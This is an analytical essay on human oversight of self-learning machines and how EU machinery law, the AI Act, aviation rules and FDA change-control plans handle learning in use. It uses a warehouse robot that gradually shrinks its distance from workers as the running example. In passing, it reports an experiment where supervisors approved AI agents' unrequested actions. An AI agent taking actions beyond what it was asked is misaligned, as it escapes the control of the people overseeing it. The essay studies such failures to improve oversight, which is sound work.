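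On those terms, accepting everything earns nothing on average, since 0.80 × 4 − 0.20 × 16 = 0. A player who knows exactly when Marvin is wrong accepts only the good advice and earns 0.80 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. Suppose an update makes Marvin right 85 per cent of the time, but all the remaining mistakes concern objects it used to get right. A player who sticks to the old pattern still ignores Marvin on the 20 per cent of objects where it used to fail. The player accepts its advice on the rest, where Marvin is now right on 65 per cent of all objects and wrong on 15 per cent. Earnings fall from 3.2 cents to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents per object, even though Marvin is right more often.

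Bansal and colleagues updated Marvin for real players halfway through 150 rounds. When the update introduced new kinds of mistakes, players did worse than they would have with the old, less accurate Marvin, but their losses were temporary because they adapted. When the update removed some mistakes and added none, players did better.

Updates that add new mistakes seem to be common. In the same paper, the researchers trained one model to predict deaths in hospital using 200 patients' data and another using 5,000 patients' data. The second model was better overall, yet it was right in only 40 per cent of the cases that the first had got right. The researchers could reduce these new mistakes by penalising them during training, at first with little loss of accuracy.

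*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) extends this into a general argument, using the term "update opacity" for a user's inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. A doctor might enter the same symptoms for two similar patients, one before an update and one after, and receive different diagnoses. Two copies of the system that learn at different hospitals might also disagree. The newer answer is not necessarily better, so the doctor can't simply accept it.

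The evidence on products that learn during use is less direct. Bansal and colleagues measured the effect of one sudden update, in a game that told players after every round whether they had been right. Continuous learning might have a similar effect, but the study did not test it, and the effect could be smaller or larger. Small changes might disrupt people less because people can adjust gradually. But the warehouse supervisor gets no such feedback after each trip, and a robot that changes every day may never stay the same long enough for the supervisor to learn how it behaves.

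Adjusting can also be the wrong response. A player did well in the game by getting used to the new Marvin, but a warehouse supervisor who gets used to a gap of 0.4 metres no longer notices the problem. Hatherley's point about copies also applies to robots that learn separately, since a supervisor who moves from the cold store to the parcel depot brings expectations formed with a different robot.

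A long run of uneventful trips may reduce a supervisor's attention further. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when one faultless task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If the effect is real, the shrinking gap is close to the worst case for a human supervisor, because the robot completes 34 acceptable trips before the first untested one.

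### The objection that oversight rules do harm

Ben Green reaches a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that such policies assume people can catch an algorithm's errors, when the great majority of research suggests they can't. He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed algorithms. And they make the companies that sell the algorithms and the officials who choose them less accountable, because the human overseer was supposed to prevent the harm.

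The newer experiments support the part about false security, at least for individuals. Yan's participants felt in control even as they let unrequested actions through, and the better display for checking web agents made people more confident in their wrong answers.

The Uber crash in Tempe illustrates how blame can fall on the person supervising an automated system. Uber's design left emergencies to the operator, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the operator's failure to monitor as the probable cause, with the company's failings as contributing factors. By law, however, the NTSB does not assign blame, and much of its report dealt with Uber's poor safety culture.

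Green wrote about algorithms in government, where the official's review is often the main protection. In product safety law, oversight only supplements safe design, so Green's objection is weaker there. It still applies, because a manufacturer that can point to a human supervisor has a reason to leave a difficult hazard unsolved, and an inspector may accept this. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, adds that the Act relies on providers to make overseers aware of automation bias but doesn't adequately address how product design and working conditions cause it.

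Green's critics can point to cases where oversight works. The Parliament Magazine mentions operators who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger, and child welfare experts who corrected an algorithm's wrong advice. It is then more useful to ask how these cases differ from the failures.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions, all of which an overseer must meet. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises them, and they translate readily to the warehouse:

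- Causal power: the supervisor can change what the robot does, which for learned behaviour should include resetting it as well as stopping it.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor can find out what matters, such as the current gap and the tested minimum.
- Self-control: the supervisor can act independently and stay attentive, which is hard at the end of a night shift.
- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to oversee the robot properly, and doesn't, for example, earn a bonus for every pallet delivered.

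The Uber operator had causal power and a clear view of the road but did not stay attentive. The supervisor of the shrinking gap may be attentive and well-meaning but lack the necessary information. The conditions help to diagnose such failures, but an employer may not be able to meet them all, and staying attentive for hours is probably the hardest to arrange. Machinery law similarly directs designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration.

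In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Johann Laux argues that overseers may lack competence or have harmful incentives, so institutions should build distrust of them into the role, much as democracies do with people in power. In a warehouse, this could mean rotating supervisors, recording the reasons for their decisions and having someone else review a sample.

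Uber did something similar after the crash. It put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road for several seconds. The investigators thought these changes began to address the problem. But Uber had cameras before the crash too and hardly used them, so someone also needs to check that the operators are being monitored.

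Another reply is to change the supervisor's job so that software monitors the robot and a person makes a few clear decisions. The robot could stop learning when the gap reaches 0.5 metres and prompt the supervisor to choose between a reset and a new safety test. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work, but this exploratory result doesn't establish a cause.

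Asking supervisors fewer questions is not enough by itself. The participants who set rules in Yan's experiment answered about 11 prompts instead of 18, but they approved a larger share of the unrequested actions. Clear wording wasn't enough either, since the prompts described each action in plain language. Those participants lacked a firm standard for refusing, which the tested minimum would give the robot's supervisor. It would also help if the robot kept its distance until somebody answered, because an inattentive supervisor would then cause a delay instead of an injury. This design looks promising, but none of these experiments tested it.

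The Parliament Magazine's article proposes that regulators require human oversight to be tested before anyone relies on it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework drawn from several disciplines, judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is a suitable measure for such tests. The warehouse robot's manufacturer could run a trial with dummies in place of packers, secretly set the gap to 0.45 metres, and record how many supervisors noticed, how long they took and whether they chose the reset. It would have to run the trial late in a shift, after hours in which nothing had gone wrong.

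## Limits on what a machine may learn in use

If a machine can't learn dangerous behaviour, its safety doesn't depend on a tired operator spotting that behaviour. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, mostly takes this approach. It puts safe design ahead of guards and warnings, and it doesn't allow an emergency stop button to replace other safeguards.

The rules for learning machines are in Annex III, which lists the essential health and safety requirements. Most of these rules restrict the machine, though they also give a supervisor a limited role.

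### The ban on dangerous changes

Section 1.2.1 of the annex, on control systems, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules where the change "could lead to hazardous situations". This ban also applies during the machine's learning phase. The control system itself has to prevent such changes, so forbidding them in the manual isn't enough.

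The ban applies to settings throughout the control system. It therefore covers the distance the warehouse robot keeps from people, whether that distance is a safety function or a courtesy. The distinction could still decide whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The ban also covers route software that learns to take corners too fast for the scanner, and a shift leader who lowers the minimum distance to speed up deliveries.

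The robot may still learn to cut its distance from 1.0 metre to 0.6, because the manufacturer tested that range and found it safe. A distance of 0.49 metres is harder to judge. The manufacturer stopped testing at 0.5 metres, but the Regulation doesn't forbid a change merely because it is untested. It forbids changes that "could" be hazardous. That wording helps the inspector, because without tests the manufacturer would struggle to show that a closer pass couldn't endanger anyone.

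Section 1.2.1 has three more requirements for self-evolving machines that can act with some degree of autonomy. The first requires the control system to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If the robot learns that the corridor past the canteen is a quick way to the loading dock, it may not use that corridor unless the manufacturer included it in the defined space. An inspector does not have to show that the shortcut is dangerous. The requirement does not address the shrinking gap between the robot and workers, since a robot that passes 20 centimetres from a packer is still in its own aisle.

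The second requirement is a record of how software-based safety systems make their safety-related decisions. The machine must keep these data for one year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance if an authority makes a reasoned request. This rule gives an injured worker no right to see them. A year may also be too short to capture slow changes. If a robot's behaviour changes gradually over 14 months before it hits someone, the data showing how it behaved in its first two months may already have been deleted.

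The third is that it must be possible "at all times" to correct the machine so that it remains inherently safe. This comes closer to requiring a reset than anything in Article 14 of the AI Act. Stopping the robot leaves its learned distance unchanged, so a stop button alone wouldn't correct it. But the Regulation doesn't specify who must be able to make the correction. A manufacturer might argue that its own engineers can do it remotely, which is little help to a warehouse that needs the correction at night, when those engineers may be unavailable.

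### What the manufacturer must foresee

The risk assessment must include hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behaviour that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine. The shrinking gap meets this test because the designers wrote the rule that cuts it by 2 per cent after each quiet trip, and they could have calculated in advance when it would fall below 0.5 metres.

The assessment must also cover risks from machines that work together as a whole. That probably includes a fleet of 35 robots whose shared setting would leave the tested range within minutes. In the preamble, the European Union's legislators also include software updates that the manufacturer plans at the time of sale.

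However, "intended evolution" covers only the kinds of change the designers wanted, which are also the easiest to predict. Suppose the robot learns to pass people from behind, which no designer intended, because people who don't see it coming don't complain. The manufacturer's general duty to identify hazards still applies, and so does the ban in section 1.2.1, but neither provides a method for finding behaviour that the robot hasn't developed yet.

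### A fixed limit on the warehouse robot

The manufacturer can deal with the shrinking gap by splitting the control system in two. The learning software calculates a passing distance. A separate controller, running conventional software that the learning software can't alter, compares that distance with 0.5 metres and sends the larger number to the steering. The controller changes nothing for the first 34 trips, but from the 35th onwards it keeps the gap at 0.5 metres, however small a distance the learning software calculates.

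The robot can go on learning which aisles are quick and where people like more room. The limit works without anyone watching and across the whole fleet, because each robot has its own controller. Even if all 35 robots learned the same bad lesson within six minutes, none would come closer than 0.5 metres to a person.

If the limit applies only to the distance the robot actually keeps, the learning software can go on cutting its proposed distance, which will be down to about 0.2 metres after 80 trips. If each complaint undoes one cut, packers would have to complain 46 times before the robot gave them any more room. The manufacturer should therefore stop the proposed distance at 0.5 metres as well, so that the first complaint has an effect.

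The controller also depends on accurate measurements. If they can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the limit has to be 0.55 metres to guarantee 0.5. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second also covers half a metre in a third of a second. A sensible limit would therefore make the robot slow down as it gets closer to someone.

Safety engineers already work with the idea of limits. CEN's *Safety of machinery* (2022), a technical report adopted from an international one, explains how to assess the risks of machine learning in machines "designed to act within specific limits". The method suits hazards that engineers can measure, for example by speed, force, distance, temperature or position.

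If the state of the art makes it impossible to meet the objective of a requirement, Annex III requires the manufacturer only to come as close as it can. This leeway shouldn't extend to the shrinking gap, because a simple controller can stop it. The leeway matters more for hazards that no simple controller can detect.

### Where a fixed limit fails

A robot that has learned to approach people from behind may keep 0.6 metres away on every trip and never trigger the limit, but a packer who hasn't noticed it could step back into it. The manufacturer could add a rule against approaching from behind, but the controller would then need to know which way a person is facing. A laser scanner measures only distance, so the manufacturer would probably need a camera and a model trained to recognise how people stand.

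Even a well-chosen limit can fail if it depends on a learned sensor. Suppose the controller keeps the robot at least 0.5 metres from people and relies on the camera software to find them. If the software misses a kneeling worker, the controller has no detected person to measure the distance from. The robot then drives into the worker even though the controller is working as its designers intended.

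The manufacturer could avoid this by applying the limit to every object the laser scanner detects. The scanner can measure the distance to a kneeling worker without recognising them as a person. But then the robot must also stay 0.5 metres away from shelves and parked pallets, so a robot 1 metre wide would need 2 metres of free space in every aisle, which many warehouses don't have. The manufacturer could compromise by letting the robot pass close to objects only where a fixed map shows a shelf, and only at walking pace or slower.

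If the manufacturer decides it needs a learned sensor, freezing the model at least keeps the test results valid. A sensor that kept learning might, for example, stop detecting people in dark jackets because stopping for them took time. The ban on hazardous changes would forbid that, but the fixed limit wouldn't prevent it, because the limit depends on the sensor. The safeguards would then have to include thorough testing of the sensor and perhaps a second sensor of a different kind.

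### What is left for a supervisor

The Regulation provides for a supervisor of driverless mobile machines, who could help with hazards that the machine's limits don't cover. Where relevant, the machine must have a "supervisory function", a device that remotely sends the supervisor information and alerts and accepts a few orders. The supervisor can stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or on a screen, and its protective devices are working. If the function isn't active, the machine must not be able to operate.

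The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself. The supervisor's orders can make it more cautious but can't override those functions. If the supervisor restarts the robot without noticing a packer in front of it, the robot must still brake. This division of work is sensible because people often miss things in experiments on supervision.

Read literally, the supervisor may use this function only to stop the robot, start it or move it to safety, not to reset its learned settings. The correction required by section 1.2.1 would have to be made another way, such as through a maintenance terminal. This would prevent a hurried supervisor from changing the settings from the same screen, but the warehouse would need someone on shift who can use the terminal.

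Section 1.1.6, on ergonomics, affects how much monitoring a manufacturer can ask of operators. Designers must reduce operators' fatigue and stress as far as possible, taking into account principles such as "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". The annex defines operators as people who operate or adjust a machine, among other tasks, so the term presumably includes a supervisor who stops and starts robots.

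This principle could seem to conflict with a duty to oversee. A provider might try to satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act with a camera feed, a stop button and an instruction to watch the screen throughout the shift. Under section 1.1.6, that would be poor design, because it relies on the kind of attention that failed in the Uber crash. The Commission has to write requirements equivalent to Article 14 into Annex III, so the annex will eventually contain both rules, and manufacturers will have to satisfy both.

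Human supervision can work if the machine calls the supervisor when it needs one. The Regulation describes the supervision of driverless machines as "non permanent" and requires alerts about unforeseen or dangerous situations that need the supervisor to intervene. An alarm at 0.5 metres would fit this requirement well. But a machine can raise an alarm only about something it can detect. It can be programmed to report a number outside the tested range, but not to report that it has started to surprise people from behind. Someone who walks the aisles for ten minutes each shift might notice that without having to concentrate for hours.

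Section 1.1.6 also requires self-evolving machines, where relevant, to respond to people appropriately and to communicate what they are going to do and why, in a way that operators can understand. The warehouse robot could project its route onto the floor to warn a packer who might otherwise step back into it. But it could announce each planned pass at 0.5 metres without disclosing that it had learned to pass closer than the full metre it used to keep. If the "why" had to include what the robot had learned, as in "passing closer because nobody complained on the last 34 trips", a supervisor could spot the faulty reasoning at once.

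### Outside assessment of learned safety functions

Learned safety functions can fail in ways that a fixed limit can't prevent, so the Regulation requires a notified body to assess some of them. These are the self-evolving safety components and built-in systems in Part A of Annex I. Manufacturers of products in Part B can avoid this assessment by following a suitable harmonised standard. In the preamble, legislators justify the requirement by saying that such systems depend on data, are opaque, act autonomously and are connected to other systems, all of which can make harm more likely and more severe.

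Notified bodies agreed in the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) to assess only the built-in learning system, not the whole robot. An assessor could therefore approve the robot's person detection without examining the route software, which might learn to drive too fast for the robot to stop in time. The manufacturer remains responsible for how the parts work together.

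The Commission can move a category from Part A to Part B as technology and knowledge advance. Grounds for placing a product in Part A include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. If standards for learned safety functions mature, manufacturers may one day be able to assess these functions themselves.

### The dispute over "self-evolving"

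Legislators never defined "self-evolving behaviour". If it means learning in use, a manufacturer can avoid compulsory outside assessment by freezing the model before sale. If it also covers models that learned only during training, a notified body must examine almost every safety function based on machine learning, including frozen software that fails to detect a kneeling worker.

The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrower reading. A frozen model no longer evolves, and Annex III uses similar words for changes that occur during a machine's lifecycle, after it is sold. The preamble also excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" from compulsory outside assessment.

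But the same sentence of the preamble describes the excluded software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", which fits a conventional controller better than a model trained on thousands of pictures of people. A frozen model falls between the two descriptions. The legislators' reasons for outside assessment also partly apply to it, since it depends on its training data and can be as opaque as a model that keeps learning.

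The ban in section 1.2.1 gives the broader reading some further support. Because safety functions may not learn anything that could create a hazard, cautious manufacturers will freeze most of them. The notified bodies would then have very little to examine under the narrow reading, which seems odd for a category that legislators considered risky enough for Part A. This argument isn't conclusive, because legislators may have wanted an outside check on the few manufacturers that let safety functions learn.

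The testing company Intertek, which sells assessments, favours the broader reading. Its *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery* calls this reading a "capability-based approach", and in a longer article the company treats training itself as the evolution.

The trade union confederation ETUC, for which Ståhl and Romani write, has a different interest but a similar view of the rule's scope. It calls Annex I clear and says it covers machines that use AI in a safety function. Several industry associations have asked for compulsory assessment to start at least 24 months after the Commission's guide to the Regulation settles the topic. ETUC objects that nobody knows when the guide will be ready, so the delay could last indefinitely.

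The European Commission has only hinted at its view. In the *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024), its staff equated high-risk AI in machinery with self-evolving safety systems. The AI Act's definition of high-risk doesn't require a system to keep learning, so equating the two might suggest the broader reading. But the draft carries a warning that it is not an official position, and the staff may have equated the two only because Part A contains no other AI systems.

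Technical standards can't settle the question. The final request, in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025), forbids standards bodies from defining legally relevant terms that the Regulation leaves undefined. It asked for the first standards on self-evolving machines by 20 January 2026. *Inside the Machinery Expert Group meeting*, by the British trade association CEA, lists AI safety functions and autonomous behaviour among the areas where existing standards may have gaps.

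That leaves the guide, which won't bind anyone. The European Commission's minutes of an April 2025 meeting, *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), state that only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The experts drafting the guide have also found it hard to agree. By April 2026, their chapter on AI safety functions had met with a "wide variety of positions", according to the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group's *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026).

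The Commission's expert group approved four other chapters on 5 November 2026. The *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* from IBF Solutions, which sells compliance software, reports that one of them explains parts of section 1.2.1. But those parts concern cyberattacks and software logs, not the ban on hazardous learning. The chapters on AI safety functions and driverless mobile machines were still unfinished ten weeks before the Regulation was due to apply.

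The dispute may affect few products at first. At the April 2025 meeting, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines seem to use AI-based safety systems. The UK government also expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk for now, according to the *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy. The EU's machinery rules apply in Northern Ireland, and the government plans to align Great Britain's rules with the Machinery Regulation.

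The same document describes another way for a frozen model to count as high-risk. Part B lists protective devices designed to detect people. Their makers can avoid outside assessment by following a harmonised standard, but the UK government considers that products with this option still meet the AI Act's condition about outside assessment. A person-detection camera with a frozen model could therefore be high-risk if it is sold as a separate component. If the robot's manufacturer develops the same software and builds it into its own robot, the software may not count as high-risk by this route, though the packers face the same danger.

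Until the Court or the Commission clarifies the term, a manufacturer with a frozen person-detection model would be wise to consult a notified body anyway. If it relies on the narrow reading and that reading is wrong, it will have sold every robot without the required assessment.

### Feedback loops under the AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Providers must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

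The shrinking gap can produce a feedback loop. As the robot comes closer, some packers step out of its way or start using another aisle. Fewer people are then left to complain, and the robot treats the drop in complaints as approval and comes closer still. "Biased" can describe a distance that is too small because the people who minded have left, as well as discrimination between groups of people.

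Article 15 deals with the cause of the robot's drift towards packers, whereas a fixed limit only restricts how close it gets. To comply with Article 15, the provider might stop counting silence as approval, have the robot ask packers about its distance once a week, and record how often people step aside. The robot might then settle at a comfortable 0.8 metres, but with only the limit it would still drift down to 0.5 metres and stay there.

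However, "as far as possible" allows a provider to weaken a loop without removing it, and a distance that shrinks more slowly will still become dangerous eventually. The two rules therefore work best together. Both may apply to machinery in time, because Article 15 is among the rules that the Commission must carry over.

### Aviation

Aviation has generally avoided such loops by not letting systems learn in service. Engineers train a model on the ground and freeze it, and the authority approves that version. If flight data later suggest an improvement, the manufacturer trains a new version and tests it before any aircraft uses it. The drawback is that the system can't adapt during a flight to conditions its training didn't cover.

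The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing binding rules for AI that build on its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that works with them. According to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, which sets out the rulemaking task, the new rules also respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 15. That article's rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning, so a frozen model satisfies it automatically.

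EASA published its first proposal in November 2025 and planned a second for 2026 to adapt the general framework to each area of aviation. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the first covers supervised learning, in which developers label the training examples, and unsupervised learning, in which the software looks for patterns in unlabeled data. These terms describe how a model learns but don't specify when it must stop, so they don't by themselves rule out learning in service.

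A model still needs checks after it is frozen. In a paper on its approach to AI, EASA warns that AI systems may be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating conditions, and that people may trust them too much or too little. It therefore considers assurance important throughout a system's life.

The warehouse robot's manufacturer could copy the aviation approach by letting its robots change only through updates it has tested, but the robots would then adapt more slowly to each building. A robot in a cold store might have to wait months for an update that deals with its icy floor, whereas one that learned within fixed limits could start braking earlier on the first morning.

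## New assessment and advance approval of changes

An assessment made before sale describes the product as it was then. In its 2020 report, the European Commission suggested that a self-learning product might need a second assessment if its autonomous behaviour changed the use the manufacturer had foreseen and also affected compliance with safety requirements.

Because of the "and", the suggestion, read strictly, would not have covered a warehouse robot that has cut its distance from packers to 0.49 metres. The robot still carries pallets from the same shelves to the same loading dock, so its intended use hasn't changed. The Commission also floated the broader idea of a new risk assessment for any product that undergoes important changes during its lifetime, such as taking on a function the manufacturer had not foreseen. It wanted "the appropriate economic operator" to carry out the assessment,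 but did not specify who that would be.

According to the Commission, existing rules treated a software update like maintenance if it did not significantly modify the product or add risks that the first assessment had missed. If an update did modify the product substantially, the whole product might count as new, and its compliance then had to be checked again. The 2020 suggestion applied the same reasoning to changes that a product makes to itself.

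### When a change requires a new assessment

Machinery law and the AI Act both now require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but they define the term differently.

| | Machinery Regulation, Article 3(16) | AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of change | Physical or digital change after sale or first use | Change to a high-risk AI system after sale or first use |
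| Not substantial if | The manufacturer foresaw or planned it | The provider foresaw or planned it in the initial conformity assessment |
| Required effect | A new hazard or a greater risk | An effect on compliance with the high-risk requirements, or a different intended purpose |
| Further condition | The change calls for certain new protective measures | None |
| Special rule for learning in use | None | Changes that the provider determined and documented in advance are exempt |

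Under European Union machinery law, a change that increases risk counts as a substantial modification only if it also makes it necessary to add guards or protective devices that require altering the existing safety control system, or to take extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. This condition makes sense for a warehouse that fits a stronger motor to a machine and then needs a new safety gate with its own sensors.

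The test for a substantial change works badly when the robot reduces its distance from the packers, because the classification depends on the repair even though the packers are in the same danger. If the warehouse can remove the danger by resetting the distance to 1 metre, it needs no new protective device, so the change arguably isn't substantial. If only a separate controller that enforces a minimum distance can remove the danger, the change probably is substantial.

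The AI Act has no such condition, and a new purpose is enough even if the risk stays the same. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys software to rank outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The personnel department later reconfigures it to assess existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if they were not foreseen in the initial assessment.

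Other cases are less clear. The department might retrain the software every year on recent applications of the same kind, which could slightly change how well it works for different groups. Or it might use the vendor's menu to lower the score an applicant needs to reach the shortlist. This changes who gets interviews without changing the code or training data.

As Schnurr points out, the Commission's handbook on product rules says that manufacturers doing a new assessment don't have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification hasn't affected. A manufacturer that changes only the passing distance wouldn't have to test the robot's battery again.

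### Changes without an author or a date

These definitions work well when a warehouse fits longer forks to a robot or a manufacturer releases new software. In both cases, someone decides on the change, it happens on a particular day, and that person can compare the product before and after. The railway rules that the Commission cited as a model in 2020 put the duty on whoever makes the modification.

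Machinery law treats a person who carries out a substantial modification as the manufacturer of the modified machine, which presupposes that there is such a person. Nobody fits that description for the shrinking gap. The manufacturer wrote the learning rule but never chose 0.49 metres. The warehouse supplied the trips, the packers didn't complain, and nobody decided anything on trip 35.

The date is just as hard to determine. Suppose an authority required a new assessment whenever a safety-related setting changed by more than 10 per cent. If it compared each distance with the previous one, it would find a change of 2 per cent every time and never act. If it compared each distance with the original metre, it would act after the sixth trip, because 0.98⁶ is about 0.89. The AI Act suggests using the original product as the baseline, since its definition refers to the initial conformity assessment,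 but the machinery definition mentions no baseline.

A new assessment would also take longer than the change. If a notified body needed ten working days and the robot kept making 80 trips a day, the robot would make 800 more trips before the certificate arrived, and the certificate would describe settings it no longer used. To prevent that mismatch, somebody would have to switch off the learning and save the settings before the notified body tested them. A warehouse with 35 robots that learn separately might have 35 different sets of settings.

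Machinery law does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the manufacturer foresaw it, however dangerous the change is. The shrinking gap was predictable before the sale, so it may fall under this exception. The rule on substantial modification would then not apply, but the manufacturer would still have to correct the design because the robot would break the ban on hazardous changes to its own settings.

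### Assessing the range instead of each change

Assessors can avoid these problems by examining what the product may learn, rather than each thing it learns. If they check all passing distances from 0.5 to 1.0 metre before the sale, it doesn't matter who chooses 0.73 metres or when.

Article 43(4) of the AI Act allows advance approval of changes to high-risk systems that continue to learn. Changes to the system and its performance do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them at the initial conformity assessment and described them in the technical documentation. Schnurr adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment, because anything beyond them could create new risks.

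The provider decides how broad to make that first assessment. Schnurr calls this a strategic choice, since it affects how much reassessment is needed later and who has to do it. A broad range is convenient for the provider but needs more evidence. A robot manufacturer that declares a range of 0.2 to 1.0 metres should have to show that 0.2 metres is safe, which it probably can't do.

The exemption doesn't apply to the warehouse robot, because the July 2026 amendments took machinery out of most of the Act. The Commission also doesn't have to carry Article 43 over into machinery law. The robot's manufacturer can still rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the machinery definition, which doesn't require it to have written down the planned changes or had anyone examine them. The manufacturer therefore has more freedom than the provider of a learning medical device. The Commission could reduce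 this difference when it writes the new machinery requirements, because the articles it must carry over include the duty to keep technical documentation.

### Whether learning changes a design

The July 2026 amendments raise a similar question about products that are already on sale. Under the AI Act's transition rule, a high-risk system that reached the market before the high-risk duties start to apply is exempt from them unless its design later changes significantly. According to Recital 39 of the preamble, the exemption covers a whole type and model. If a company lawfully sells one unit of an AI-based medical scanner before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling identical units after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements. If the design then changes significantly, the provider must comply in full, including with the conformity assessment.

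Suppose each scanner keeps learning from the images taken at its own hospital. The legislators don't say whether that changes its design.

What a scanner learns probably doesn't change its design. "Design" normally means what the provider drew up for the whole type, such as the sensors, the structure of the model and the rule by which it learns, so a scanner that learns is working as designed. What one scanner learns doesn't alter the type, and the exemption applies to the type. The opposite reading would also be hard to apply, because each scanner could lose its exemption on a different day without the provider noticing.

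On this reading, however, a scanner sold in July 2028 could learn for ten years, end up reading images quite differently and never have to meet the high-risk requirements. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) If the provider instead retrained the model at its headquarters, tested it and installed it on every scanner, that might well count as a significant design change. The provider would then lose its exemption, even though this route involves more testing and could lead to the same parameters.

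A sensible compromise would treat learning as part of the design only while it stays within limits that the provider documented before the duties began to apply. Learning beyond those limits would count as a design change. Recital 39 allows this interpretation, though it doesn't require providers of exempt systems to document any limits.

### Guidance from the Commission

The Commission plans guidelines on substantial modification. They appear in a list of forthcoming AI Act guidelines reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In June 2026, Schnurr described them as still in development, and no draft seems to have been published since.

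Schnurr wants them to include criteria, a catalogue of the kinds of change that can affect risk, and lists of examples that do and do not meet the criteria. The Commission could borrow the method from its draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The test in that draft is whether a software update introduces new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks the manufacturer had already identified. For the robot, the equivalent test would be whether a learned setting creates a new way to hurt someone or makes a known kind of collision more likely.

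Schnurr also warns against defining substantial modification so broadly that companies stop improving their systems to avoid new paperwork. CERRE, the think tank that published the paper, received support or input for the series from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. These companies have an interest in easy updates, although CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the content. The warning is still reasonable, because a manufacturer that has found out about the kneeling worker should be able to fix the problem quickly without creating legal problems for itself.

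Technical standards offer some help in the meantime. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies had published one harmonised standard for high-risk AI by October 2026, on quality management. The AI Act requires a provider's quality management system to include procedures for managing modifications, but these are useful only once somebody at the company knows that a change has happened.

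### Advance approval in the United States

American medical device law lets a manufacturer get future changes approved together with the device. Ordinarily, the manufacturer must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan". The manufacturer can then make the changes it describes without a new application, provided it follows the plan.

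The statute has two useful safeguards. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a manufacturer can't get a weak device approved by promising to improve it. And when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a new device because it is equivalent to one already on the market, it must compare the new device with the version that the FDA reviewed, not one changed later under a plan, so that changes don't accumulate from one product to the next.

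The FDA's current guidance on change control plans for AI is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), issued in August 2025 after an earlier final version in December 2024. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) noted that such plans may be particularly useful for AI devices designed to evolve over time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the current guidance also explains when a change still needs a new application and includes a flowchart and example scenarios.

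A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarises. Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and wants to be able to make it work with a new brand of scanner:

- The description of modifications specifies the change. The company will retrain the model on images from the new brand, and the software will still do the same job for the same kinds of patients.
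- The modification protocol sets out how the company will develop, test and introduce the change. It might require a set of test images that the company never uses for training, and a minimum share of strokes that the new version must detect.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks. Retraining could make the software worse on images from the old brand, so the company has to explain how it will detect and prevent that.

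If the new version fails its test, the company may not release it under the plan. The company also cannot simply lower the pass mark, because changing the plan generally requires another application.

Manufacturers following the guidance state whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will be the same on every device or differ from place to place. The guidance therefore allows for a device that learns differently in each hospital. But such a device would need to test itself reliably, with nobody there to question a borderline result. The stroke software would also need a record of which patients really had a stroke, and a hospital may not establish that until days later.

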